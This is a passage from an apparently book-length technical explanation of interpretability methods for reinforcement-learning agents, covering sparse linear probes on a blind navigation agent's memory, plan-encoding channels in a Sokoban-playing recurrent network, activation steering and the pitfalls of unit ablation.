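A decision tree of depth 1 can find a fact only if a single unit encodes it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for a small group of units instead. Their agent has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house without seeing anything. It receives the coordinates of its goal, its position and heading relative to where it started, and its previous action. It can move forward by 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 10°, or stop. It reaches the goal in 95% of episodes, by paths about 63% as efficient as the shortest ones. Without memory, it almost never reaches the goal.

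The agent spends most of an episode close to a wall. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that it finds obstacles by bumping into them. It has no collision sensor, so it would have to detect collisions from its last action and its change of position. If a step forward moved it less than usual, it probably hit something.

The agent's memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Wijmans and colleagues analysed the hidden state and the cell state of each layer, a total of 3,072 numbers. They trained a linear probe on a million recorded steps to predict whether the last action had caused a collision. The probe was 98% accurate in houses new to both it and the agent. They then retrained it with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. The ten numbers with the largest remaining weights, 0.3% of the memory, were enough for 96% accuracy.

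Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. Always answering "no collision" is a harder baseline to beat, but they don't report how often the agent collides. If it collided on 4% of steps, this baseline would score 96%, the same as the ten numbers. An agent that stays close to walls probably collides more often than that. If it collided on 20% of steps, the baseline would score only 80%, but a probe with 96% accuracy could still miss a fifth of the collisions. Many steps are also easy to classify, because the agent receives its previous action as an input and is unlikely to hit anything when turning on the spot. Distinguishing forward steps that succeed from those that don't is harder, and an AUC computed on forward steps alone would measure how good the detector is.

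The clustering of the ten-number vectors is further evidence that the detector is real. When Wijmans and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, they formed four clusters, one each for collisions, successful forward steps, left turns and right turns. A probe that merely exploited a low collision rate would not produce a separate collision cluster. The clusters show that the ten numbers also encode turn direction. The paper calls the units collision-detection neurons, but the 96% is for all ten together, and any one of them might be a poor detector.

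### How a sparse probe chooses

A probe with few non-zero weights is called sparse. The most direct way to get one is to set a hard limit k on the number of units it may use and find the best probe within that limit. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten numbers out of 3,072, so trying them all is impossible. The penalty that Wijmans and colleagues used is a common substitute. Training minimises

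prediction error + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

where w_i is the weight of unit i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising a weight from zero costs λ for every unit of weight, from the very start, so the weight stays at zero unless it reduces the error by more than that. A penalty on the squared weights is different. It costs almost nothing near zero, so it leaves most weights small but not zero.

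Wijmans and colleagues first rescaled all 3,072 numbers to the same mean and spread. Otherwise, a unit whose value varied only slightly would need a large weight to have any influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1,000. For each probe, they sorted the numbers by the size of their weights and counted how many were needed to retain 99% of that probe's performance. They chose the λ that gave the smallest count without much loss of accuracy.

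*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which searches language models for neurons that respond to particular features of text, uses two other methods. One trains a series of probes, each restricted to the units with the largest weights in the one before. The other finds the best possible probe for a given k, with a proof that no other choice does better, but it is feasible only when k is small. In both cases a final ordinary probe, trained on just the selected neurons, replaces the weights from the search. *ESSI* (2026), which applies the exact method to image models, writes the problem as

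minimise Σ c_n · max(0, 1 − y_n(w · z_n + b)) + (1/2ρ) ‖w‖²  with at most k non-zero weights

Here z_n holds the units' values on example n, y_n is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if not, b is a constant, and ρ controls an additional mild penalty on large weights. The factor c_n makes rare cases count more, so the probe can't do well by always answering "no".

To save time, both studies first keep only the units whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" cases. *ESSI* keeps 50, which leaves about 10 billion ways to choose ten. This filter can discard useful units. In the invented Breakout example, unit 2 held only the interfering signal that had to be subtracted from unit 1. Its average would be the same in both cases, so the filter would remove it before the probe could use it.

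A sparse probe's choice among similar units is largely arbitrary. Suppose two units always have the same value, and the probe needs a total weight of 4 on that value. The prediction is the same however it divides the weight:

| Weights of the two units | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 16 |

The penalty on absolute weights is the same for all three rows. Real units are never quite identical, so a little noise in the recording may lead the probe to give one unit all the weight and drop its near-duplicate. Another recording of the same agent could reverse the choice. Under a hard limit on the number of units, the probe leaves out the duplicate to make room for a different unit. The squared penalty divides the weight evenly, so ten identical units would each get a tenth of it, and all ten could rank below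 a less informative unit that has no duplicates.

Near-duplicates must be common in the blind agent's memory, because each LSTM unit contributes both a cell-state value and a hidden-state value, and the two rise and fall together as long as the unit's output gate is steady. The ten selected numbers may therefore come from fewer than ten LSTM units, and many of the 3,062 discarded numbers may track collisions almost as well. The result shows that ten numbers are enough to read out collisions, but not that the agent stores collisions only there. One could test for other copies by deleting the ten from the record and fitting the sparse probe again. If ten others also reached 96%, the memory would hold the collision information in more than one place. Repeating the selection on different sets of episodes and counting how often each number is chosen would give a more stable ranking.

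### A map in the memory as a whole

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the same memory encodes the layout of the house. They trained a second network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden and cell states. This decoder passes all 3,072 numbers through several nonlinear layers and outputs a 96 by 96 grid of squares marked free or blocked. It predicts only squares within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent has been.

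They scored the plans by intersection over union, the number of squares in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in either. The average across 5,000 episodes in new houses was 32.5%, the score two regions of 100 squares would get if they shared 49. As a control, the researchers moved an untrained copy of the agent along the same paths and decoded its memory in the same way. This gave 12.5%, equivalent to about 22 shared squares. The control shows that training produced most of the information, but not that the memory contains a finished plan. The decoder was trained on many houses, which have regular layouts, and it often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had walked along. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses also depend on what the decoder learned about houses.

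A test without a decoder supports the same conclusion. A second blind agent received the first one's final memory and travelled from the same start to the same goal. After training to use such memories, it took paths 85% as efficient as the shortest, compared with 63% for the first agent. It also did better than second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. It did equally well on the return journey, so the memory isn't just a recording of the route.

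The agent thus seems to store collisions in a form that can be read from ten units, while the researchers used its entire memory to recover the layout. This contrast is only suggestive, because they never looked for the smallest group of units that would support a floor plan. A small group is unlikely to be enough, given how much detail a floor plan contains. Ten on-or-off units can distinguish 1,024 situations, far fewer than the number of floor plans, whereas one such unit can record whether the last step hit a wall.

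Even whether an agent appears to have a map can depend on the score used. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding on an agent with a depth camera, the untrained control scored higher on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained agent scored higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free squares and the share of blocked squares that the decoder gets right. They conclude that the evidence is mixed for agents that can see.

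A fact can also be spread over very few units. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent without recurrent memory in which only three neurons of one layer are active. No single one explains more than 27% of the variance in the agent's estimate of future reward, but a small nonlinear network using all three explains 99%. Some of that gain may come from the nonlinearity, since the single-neuron figures are for linear fits. One of the three also scores close to zero at distinguishing the agent's actions, so a ranking of action detectors would place it last. Yet removing it lowers the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4.

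## A Sokoban agent: labelling channels by the moves they predict

The studies of the Doom, maze and capture-the-flag agents each explained only a few memory units. For an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers inspected all 96 channels of its recurrent memory, labelled 75 of them, and traced some of the weights through which one channel affects another.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. So it helps to plan a box's whole route before moving it.

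### A memory laid out like the board

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a planning algorithm. Many planning agents contain a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out moves in it. Their agent is a neural network that learns from reward, with no such model or search procedure.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory consists of grids instead of a list. Each layer of the Sokoban network has 32 such grids, or channels, with one unit for every square of the board. A unit's update depends on the 3-by-3 patch around its square in every channel of the same layer and of the layer before, and in the encoded picture of the board. The network uses the same weights at every square. The update follows the usual LSTM equations, except that the output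 gate lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse a unit's sign as well as scale its value.

The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. The last layer feeds back into the first, so the network makes nine updates in sequence per move. A 3-by-3 patch carries information only one square per update. To speed this up, the network also computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them back in at every square.

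After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. An LSTM with the same number of layers and ticks, but a plain vector for its memory, solved 74%. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move, which gave the network more computation on the same picture. This raised the DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but didn't improve a plain LSTM's. This suggests that the DRC uses the extra time to plan, but it doesn't show what a plan looks like in the network's memory.

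In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 2 billion steps and published it. The levels are 10 by 10 squares with four boxes, and the agent solves 76.6% of the medium ones. Its hidden state has 9,600 values, since each of its three layers has 32 channels and each channel has one value for each of the 100 squares.

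The channels of a DRC are easier to read than 9,600 units in a plain vector. In a plain LSTM, every unit has its own weights and its position in the list has no meaning, so if the network recorded which squares a box will cross, the order of the units would not show which unit belonged to which square. In a DRC, the shared weights give a channel much the same role at every square. A researcher can draw the channel as a picture, lay it over the board and see whether the bright squares form a route. There are 96 pictures to label instead of 9,600 units, and each move provides 100 values for checking a label.

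Most of the pictures are offset from the board by one square, so a channel's activity for one square appears at a neighbouring square. To correct for this, the researchers tried 25 shifts of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one that fitted best.

### Planned moves in the whole memory at a square

Before anyone labelled single channels, two groups looked for plans with linear probes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on a symbolic 8-by-8 version of the board for 250 million steps. They gave every square two labels, one for the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square and one for the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. Either label can be "never". Researchers can fill in the labels only after the episode has ended.

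The probe uses 160 weights to predict one of the five answers from the 32 cell-state values that one layer holds at one square. Widening its input to the surrounding 3-by-3 patch barely improved it, whereas a probe that received the raw board instead of the cell state gained a lot from the wider input. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square. The cell-state probes also beat the raw-board probes by a wide margin, so they weren't simply computing the route from the board.

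The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected chains from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the chains grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes abandons a chain that leads nowhere or reassigns a box to another target. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from both ends at once. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

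To test whether the agent follows these plans, they steered it. A probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the vector for "right" to the cell state at a square should make the network treat that square as one where a box goes right. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. Vectors from untrained probes of similar length served as a control. The figures are percentages of 200 levels, averaged over five probes:

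| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, though their results varied widely (a standard deviation of 32.7 points around the 33.7% mean). They may have done well partly because these levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that stops the agent from taking the short one leaves it with the long one. The box result in layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never produced it.

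Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a similar probe on much harder levels. It received the hidden and cell states of all three layers, 192 values per square. It predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 86.4%, and predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. Its F1 score for the agent's own movements was 72.3%.

They also steered more selectively. Let h be the values at a square, p the probe's weights for the desired direction, and α a target for the probe's score p·h. The smallest change that reaches the target is

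h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

so the network is left alone when the score is already high enough. Steering changed the next move as intended in 49.3% of cases for boxes, but in only 7.1% for the agent. Many failures with boxes came from directions that would have trapped the box, which the agent avoided. Counting a case as a success if any of the alternative directions worked without trapping the box raised the rates to 82.5% and 20.7%.

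The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own route, with success rates above 90% in one and 7.1% in the other. The levels probably account for most of the difference. Bush's agent had to walk to the boxes by one of two free routes, so it only had to choose its own path. In a hard level, the required box pushes largely determine where the agent has to stand. Taufeeque and colleagues could also set the agent's route with the agent probe when they built a level with two equally good paths to a single box.

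### Ninety-six channels, twenty-one without a label

A probe mixes many channels, so it can't show whether a plan depends on all of them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected by eye every channel of a network they had already published. They used the hidden state, which matters more than the cell state in this network. Setting the cell state to its average at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level.

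They sorted the channels into seven groups. To check the labels, they fitted a linear regression to each channel, first using only what is visible on the board (agent, floor, boxes and targets) and then adding the agent's and boxes' future moves. The last two columns give the correlation between the regression's predictions and the channel's actual values, averaged over the group:

| Group | Channels | What the channel tracks | Visible objects only | With future moves |
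|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will go in one direction | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will go in one direction | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | (in the row above) | (in the row above) |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, at every square | (two rows above) | (two rows above) |
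| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 21 | No pattern found | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The 59 path channels are the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two. A "down" channel is active at the box's square and the one below it, and a "right" channel is active at the next two squares on the route. We can read the plan from these channels without a probe by correcting for each channel's shift and sign. One "down" channel marks planned pushes with negative values, so sorting by raw activation would put its most informative squares last.

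The regression supports the box labels well, since the visible objects explain little and the future moves explain much more. But the labelled and unlabelled channels are not sharply separated. Adding future moves raises the average correlation of the unlabelled channels from 0.16 to 0.40, not far below the 0.48 of the combined channels. A channel may therefore still relate to the plan even if nobody recognised a pattern in it. The correlations may understate the fit, because the regression treats each channel as simply on or off, while the agent's plans build up gradually and include routes that it later rejects.

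Some assignments are also debatable. Channel 17 of the last layer is grouped with the combined path channels, and the informal notes describe it as strongly positive at targets and weakly negative along the boxes' future path. But the 2024 study found that it detects targets with an F1 of 97.8%, so it would fit at least as naturally among the entity channels.

The path channels also differ in how far ahead they predict moves. For each channel, Taufeeque and colleagues computed the AUC for predicting a move a given number of steps ahead. Short-term channels predict well up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels from about 10 to 50. The agent needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. While the short-term channel for the first push is active, it suppresses the short-term channel for the second push through one of its gates, and the long-term channel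 holds the second push. Once the first push is over, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

### Erasing the plan and rewriting it

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing the memory of other channels. The researchers zeroed only a channel's previous value and let the network recompute the channel from there, because setting the channel to zero altogether would also stop it from responding to the current board.

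| Channels whose memory was erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row is a control that rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them. The other channels may still have considerable influence on behaviour despite the small drop in the last row. They include the next-action channels, which lose little when their past is erased because the network can recompute them from the plan at every move. According to the notes on individual channels, ablating one entity channel changed the agent's play in 18 of 20 levels.

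Rewriting the channels tests the labels more directly. At 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the activations so that, if the labels were right, the agent should take a different action. They counted how often they could get it to take an alternative:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
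| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are weaker evidence of planning than the box-movement score. The pooled channels are the last stage before the layers that choose the action, so changing them is close to changing the action itself. The box-movement channels describe where a box should go, and several further steps turn that into a move of the agent. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers didn't exclude the moves when it was.

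Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a predictive rather than a causal representation, because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. In an invented example, channel A holds the plan, channel B only tends to rise with it, and the probe gives them weights of 2 and 1. To raise the probe's score by 5, the formula above increases A by 2 and B by 1. B accounts for a fifth of the rise in the score, but changing B does not affect the plan and may disturb something else.

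The scores support this for the agent's movements (53.2% against 20.7%) but hardly for the boxes, where the probe steered the agent about as well as the hand-labelled channels did. The margins of error around 86.3% and 82.5% overlap, and the probe's figure came from hard levels, whereas the 2025 paper generally used medium ones. The channel edits also changed whole groups, so the experiment confirms that the 20 box channels together control where boxes go, but not that each of them does.

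### Would a sparse autoencoder have found more?

Labelling channels one by one works only if the network's meaningful features coincide with its channels. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that don't match individual channels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in the memory and is trained to reconstruct each recorded state from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will have a single meaning. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on each layer's 32 hidden-state values at a square. Each autoencoder had between 512 and 2,048 directions, of which 4 to 16 could be active at once. They kept the autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and searched them by eye for features they could interpret.

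Every readable feature they found already existed as a single channel. For the last layer, the F1 scores were as follows:

| Feature | Best channel | Autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

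The autoencoder features scored an average of 5.9 points lower than the channels over all four moves. One channel is positive for unsolved targets and negative for solved ones, while the autoencoder used two features for them.

This is good evidence that the last layer's channels are a natural unit of analysis for these features. But the list of features is short and contains only objects on the board and the next move. The next-action channels pass a single fact to the output layers, so one would expect them to be easy to interpret. The comparison includes no long-range box routes, and it doesn't show whether an autoencoder could find interpretable features in the 21 unlabelled channels.

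### What the channels reveal that the probes hid

Bush's probes and the channel labels lead to the same main conclusion. In two separately trained DRC networks, the memory at a square records which way a box will leave it, and changing that record changes what the agent does. The probes required only one automatic fit and no understanding of individual channels, whereas the labelling required inspecting the whole memory by hand.

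The channels show more detail than the probes because the probes' labels leave some of it out. Bush's box label is the direction of the next push from a square, so it can't also record the push of a second box that will cross the same square later. The long-term channels do record these later pushes. A probe that picks one of five answers for each square also can't show two competing routes at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network held several plans at once, and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search by comparing plans. The channel readings later suggested that it can hold two. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, the "down" and "right" channels were both active at the box's square until only one remained active.

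### How one planned push leads to the next

Once a channel has been labelled, the weights that connect it to other channels can be interpreted too. Weights from the picture start a route by activating path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. The network then lengthens the route using what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A kernel is the 3-by-3 block of weights from one channel to another.

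Suppose a "right" channel is active at a box's square. A push to the right would move the box one square to the right, and the forward kernel activates the same channel there. The backward kernel extends the route in the opposite direction. If a box should enter a target by moving right from the square beside it, this kernel activates the channel one square further left, where the box would have to come from. Other kernels turn the route by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

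These kernels encode where a box lands after a push, which is part of the rules of the game, although nobody gave the network a model of those rules. The clean pattern is an average over many kernels, and most individual kernels don't match it exactly, often because their pattern is shifted or has an extra square or two.

Targets and walls stop the extension by adding negative values to the path channels. The same kernels then carry a negative value back along the route and erase it, so another route can grow. In one level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. When the researchers forced the activation there to be positive, the network kept the failed route and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of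 cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between routes, and that the test should have excluded those cases.

In the remaining part of the mechanism, short-term channels for different directions compete by suppressing each other at the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In the level with two equally good routes, setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active. This suppression appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

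This mechanism would explain why the agent prefers short routes even though no path channel records a route's length. A short route usually connects the box to the target first, and its activation then suppresses the alternatives. To test this, the researchers started the agent with two partly completed routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each ending two squares from the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route ended three squares from the target instead, the agent took the shorter one.

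Taufeeque and colleagues regard the activation of a route as a rough estimate of its worth, and so they call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal search. The evidence that the network represents a plan is much stronger than the evidence that it estimates a route's worth. The 2024 study used a probe to look for the values of individual plans and found none. The two-route experiment, which covers a single level, shows that activation can be higher for a route that takes more steps and therefore earns less reward.

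### Other training runs and larger boards

The researchers trained four more networks to check whether their findings were an accident of the first network's training, and labelled the new networks' channels automatically. For each channel, the procedure computes the AUC for predicting future box or agent moves in each direction, trying different shifts and both signs, and assigns a label if the best score exceeds 0.95. It found between 28 and 36 movement channels in the new networks and 38 in the original. The new networks also had similar plan extension kernels, and most of the networks showed mutual suppression between directions.

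The procedure agrees only moderately with human judgement. On the original network, its F1 against the hand labels was 73.7%, the score two lists of 38 channels would get if they shared 28. It labelled 31 channels there as box channels and 7 as agent channels, compared with 20 and 10 by hand. The two kinds are hard to tell apart by prediction alone, because an agent that pushes a box to the right also moves right. The new networks are good evidence that DRCs trained on Sokoban develop path channels, but not good evidence of exactly how many of each kind they develop.

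Larger boards test whether the mechanism works beyond the training conditions. The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the layers that choose the action require a 10 by 10 board. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple readout of 135 weights, which matched the original layers' action 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With this readout, the network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions. On winding corridors that posed no real puzzle, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on everything larger, however long it waited before moving.

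The path channels showed that, on large boards, the plan faded as it grew and died out after 10 to 15 squares. If each update passed on 90% of a square's activation to the next, 35% would be left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the plan would no longer fade. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining, and the network solved corridors of up to 25 by 25 squares and a different level enlarged to 40 by 40. The main text of their paper gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but according to the appendix 1.2 solved it, while 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop and made the activations chaotic. A factor that sustains good routes may also sustain dead ends, which would explain why 1.4 did worse than 1.2.

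Single channels haven't been labelled in the same detail in other designs, where the evidence comes from probes. The 2024 study found a similar box plan in a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick (F1 72.3%) and in a network without recurrent memory (84.5%). Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game. Even for the original network, the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and continue with another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square can make it choose a different and sometimes worse plan.

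## Whether highly ranked units matter to behaviour

Researchers test whether highly ranked units matter to behaviour by removing units in ranked order and measuring how quickly performance falls.

### Removing units from the top, the bottom and at random

The researcher removes units a few at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or in random order, and measures the agent's reward or success rate after each removal. Plotting performance against the number of units removed gives an ablation curve for each order. If the ranking reflects importance, the curve should fall fastest when the top units go first and slowest when the bottom units go first, with the random curve in between.

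The curve for units removed in random order shows how much damage comes from the number of missing units alone. The memory-halving test on the Doom agent lacked this comparison. Several random orders are needed, because a single one may happen to start with important units. If the ranking were worthless, removing its top 50 units would do more damage than removing any of 19 random sets of 50 only about once in 20 times.

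Each point on the curve also requires many episodes. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the success rate over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so two such rates have to differ by about 8 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Starting the intact and the damaged agent from the same positions usually reduces this noise. If the researcher ranks units by the damage from ablating them, the ranking and the test have to use different episodes. Otherwise, a unit that ranked high because of a few unlucky episodes would look important in the test for the same reason.

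### What to put in a unit's place

Fixing a unit at zero can give a different result from fixing it at its mean, as it did for the constant unit in the first invented record. For a flag, both values can cause problems. The flag unit in the invented Doom episode was 0 for the first half and 0.9 for the second. Fixing it at zero gives the rest of the network the signal that the event hasn't happened, even after it has. Fixing it at its mean, 0.45, gives the network a value the flag never takes, so the network may respond in a way it never does in normal play.

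Studies differ on whether fixing units at zero or at their mean does less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their mean did significantly more damage in image classifiers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in which the mean did slightly less damage. Both groups studied networks in which many units output exactly zero whenever their summed input is negative, so zero is a common value in those networks. The units of a GRU or an LSTM range from −1 to 1, and some may rarely come near zero.

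Another option is to replace the unit's values with those it had in a different episode. The unit then keeps its usual range and speed of change, but its values no longer depend on the current game.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) changed the parameters of whole modules, or groups of connected neurons, in reinforcement learning agents. In one network, setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which was meant to disable it, lowered the return (the total reward) by 36% on average, while reversing the sign of the parameters lowered it by 73%. Disabling a module mostly stopped the agent from moving along one axis, whereas reversing it made the agent move the wrong way. The size of the loss therefore depends on both what the module does and how the researcher changes it.

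### Ablation inside a loop

Holding a unit at a fixed value in a network without memory affects only the current decision, but in a recurrent network the altered value also enters the calculation of the next hidden state, and the error can spread to other units. If the agent then acts differently, its later observations also change.

The altered hidden state may be one that the network never reaches by itself. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the hidden states, so the states stayed close to a low-dimensional subspace. Changing one unit alone will usually move the state off this subspace,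 where training has had little chance to shape the network's response. Performance may then fall because the state is unfamiliar, not because the network has lost what the unit stored.

How long such an error lasts depends on its direction, meaning the combination of units that it changes. In the Yelp network, an error in the most persistent direction took about 1,000 steps to fade substantially. In the next two it took about 100, and in the others it faded faster. Suppose that an ablation adds an error of 0.001 at every step and that the network retains a fraction λ of the existing error. After T steps the error is

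0.001 · (1 − λ^T) / (1 − λ)

| Fraction retained at each step | Approximate time to fade | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.39 |

The same small push can thus have almost no effect on the memory or change it considerably. A unit that stores nothing useful may still seem important because holding its value fixed pushes the network along one of its slow directions.

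Agents can also recover from a temporary loss of memory. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) describes recurrent agents that control simulated robots with different bodies. When the agents received only zeros as their hidden state for the first 100 steps, they moved weakly, but they returned to their original reward per step once their memory was restored. This shows that the memory as a whole matters to these agents. However, zeroing the hidden state at the start is a milder disturbance than fixing one unit mid-episode, because recurrent networks usually start an episode with a hidden state of zeros and so learn to handle it.

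Cutting only part of a unit's influence avoids some of these complications. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes one such method, used on a network that decides where to stop along a track. For a full trial, the researchers set one neuron's output to the other recurrent neurons to zero but left its connections to the output layer intact. They measured how far the most likely stopping place moved, which isolates what the neuron contributes through memory. In the invented maze example, unit A had no readout weights but switched on unit B, so this method would detect A's influence even though its contribution score was zero.

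The researchers also fed the network inputs prepared in advance, so its changed decisions couldn't alter what it received next. However, this test doesn't show how the network would perform in actual play, where an agent may correct a mistake or make it worse.

### Two copies of the same fact

Ablating units one at a time can miss important ones if more than one unit stores the same fact. Suppose units A and B are both 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. The agent opens the door if 4A + 4B − 3 is positive. It has the key half the time, so each unit's mean is 0.5.

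| What the researcher fixes | Score with key | Score without key | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −3 | Opens the door only with the key |
| A at zero | 1 | −3 | Opens the door only with the key |
| B at zero | 1 | −3 | Opens the door only with the key |
| Both at zero | −3 | −3 | Never opens the door |
| A at its mean | 3 | −1 | Opens the door only with the key |
| Both at their means | 1 | 1 | Always tries to open the door |

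Fixing either unit alone has no effect on the agent's choices, but fixing both destroys the behaviour. A ranking by single-unit ablation would therefore put both at the bottom. Testing every pair would reveal their joint effect, but a memory of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and a fact may be stored in more than two units.

Removing units cumulatively helps if the two copies, A and B, have similar ranks. But a sparse probe may rank A first and B near the bottom, because B adds no information to A. Removing either the top or bottom half of the memory then leaves one copy in place, while removing a random half removes both about a quarter of the time. Random removal would therefore do more damage on average than removing the top or bottom half, even though A and B are the only units that matter.

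Amjad and colleagues found strong signs of redundancy in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one layer of 500 units, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify, but keeping only 100 of those 250 was enough for full accuracy. When units are redundant, removing them to find which ones the network can't do without gives a very different number from keeping only a few to find which are enough.

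*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model. One unit distinguished grammatical words, such as "the", from words with more content. Removing its output barely changed the model's predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The researchers then removed the whole direction that carried this distinction across the layer, which increased the model's error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. They conclude that the unit reliably indicates that the model is using the feature, but the model doesn't need it to do so. The effect of removing the direction was only 1.6 times as strong at grammatical words, so the direction probably carried other information too.

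### Selective units in image classifiers

The best-known tests of whether readable units matter come from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's error.

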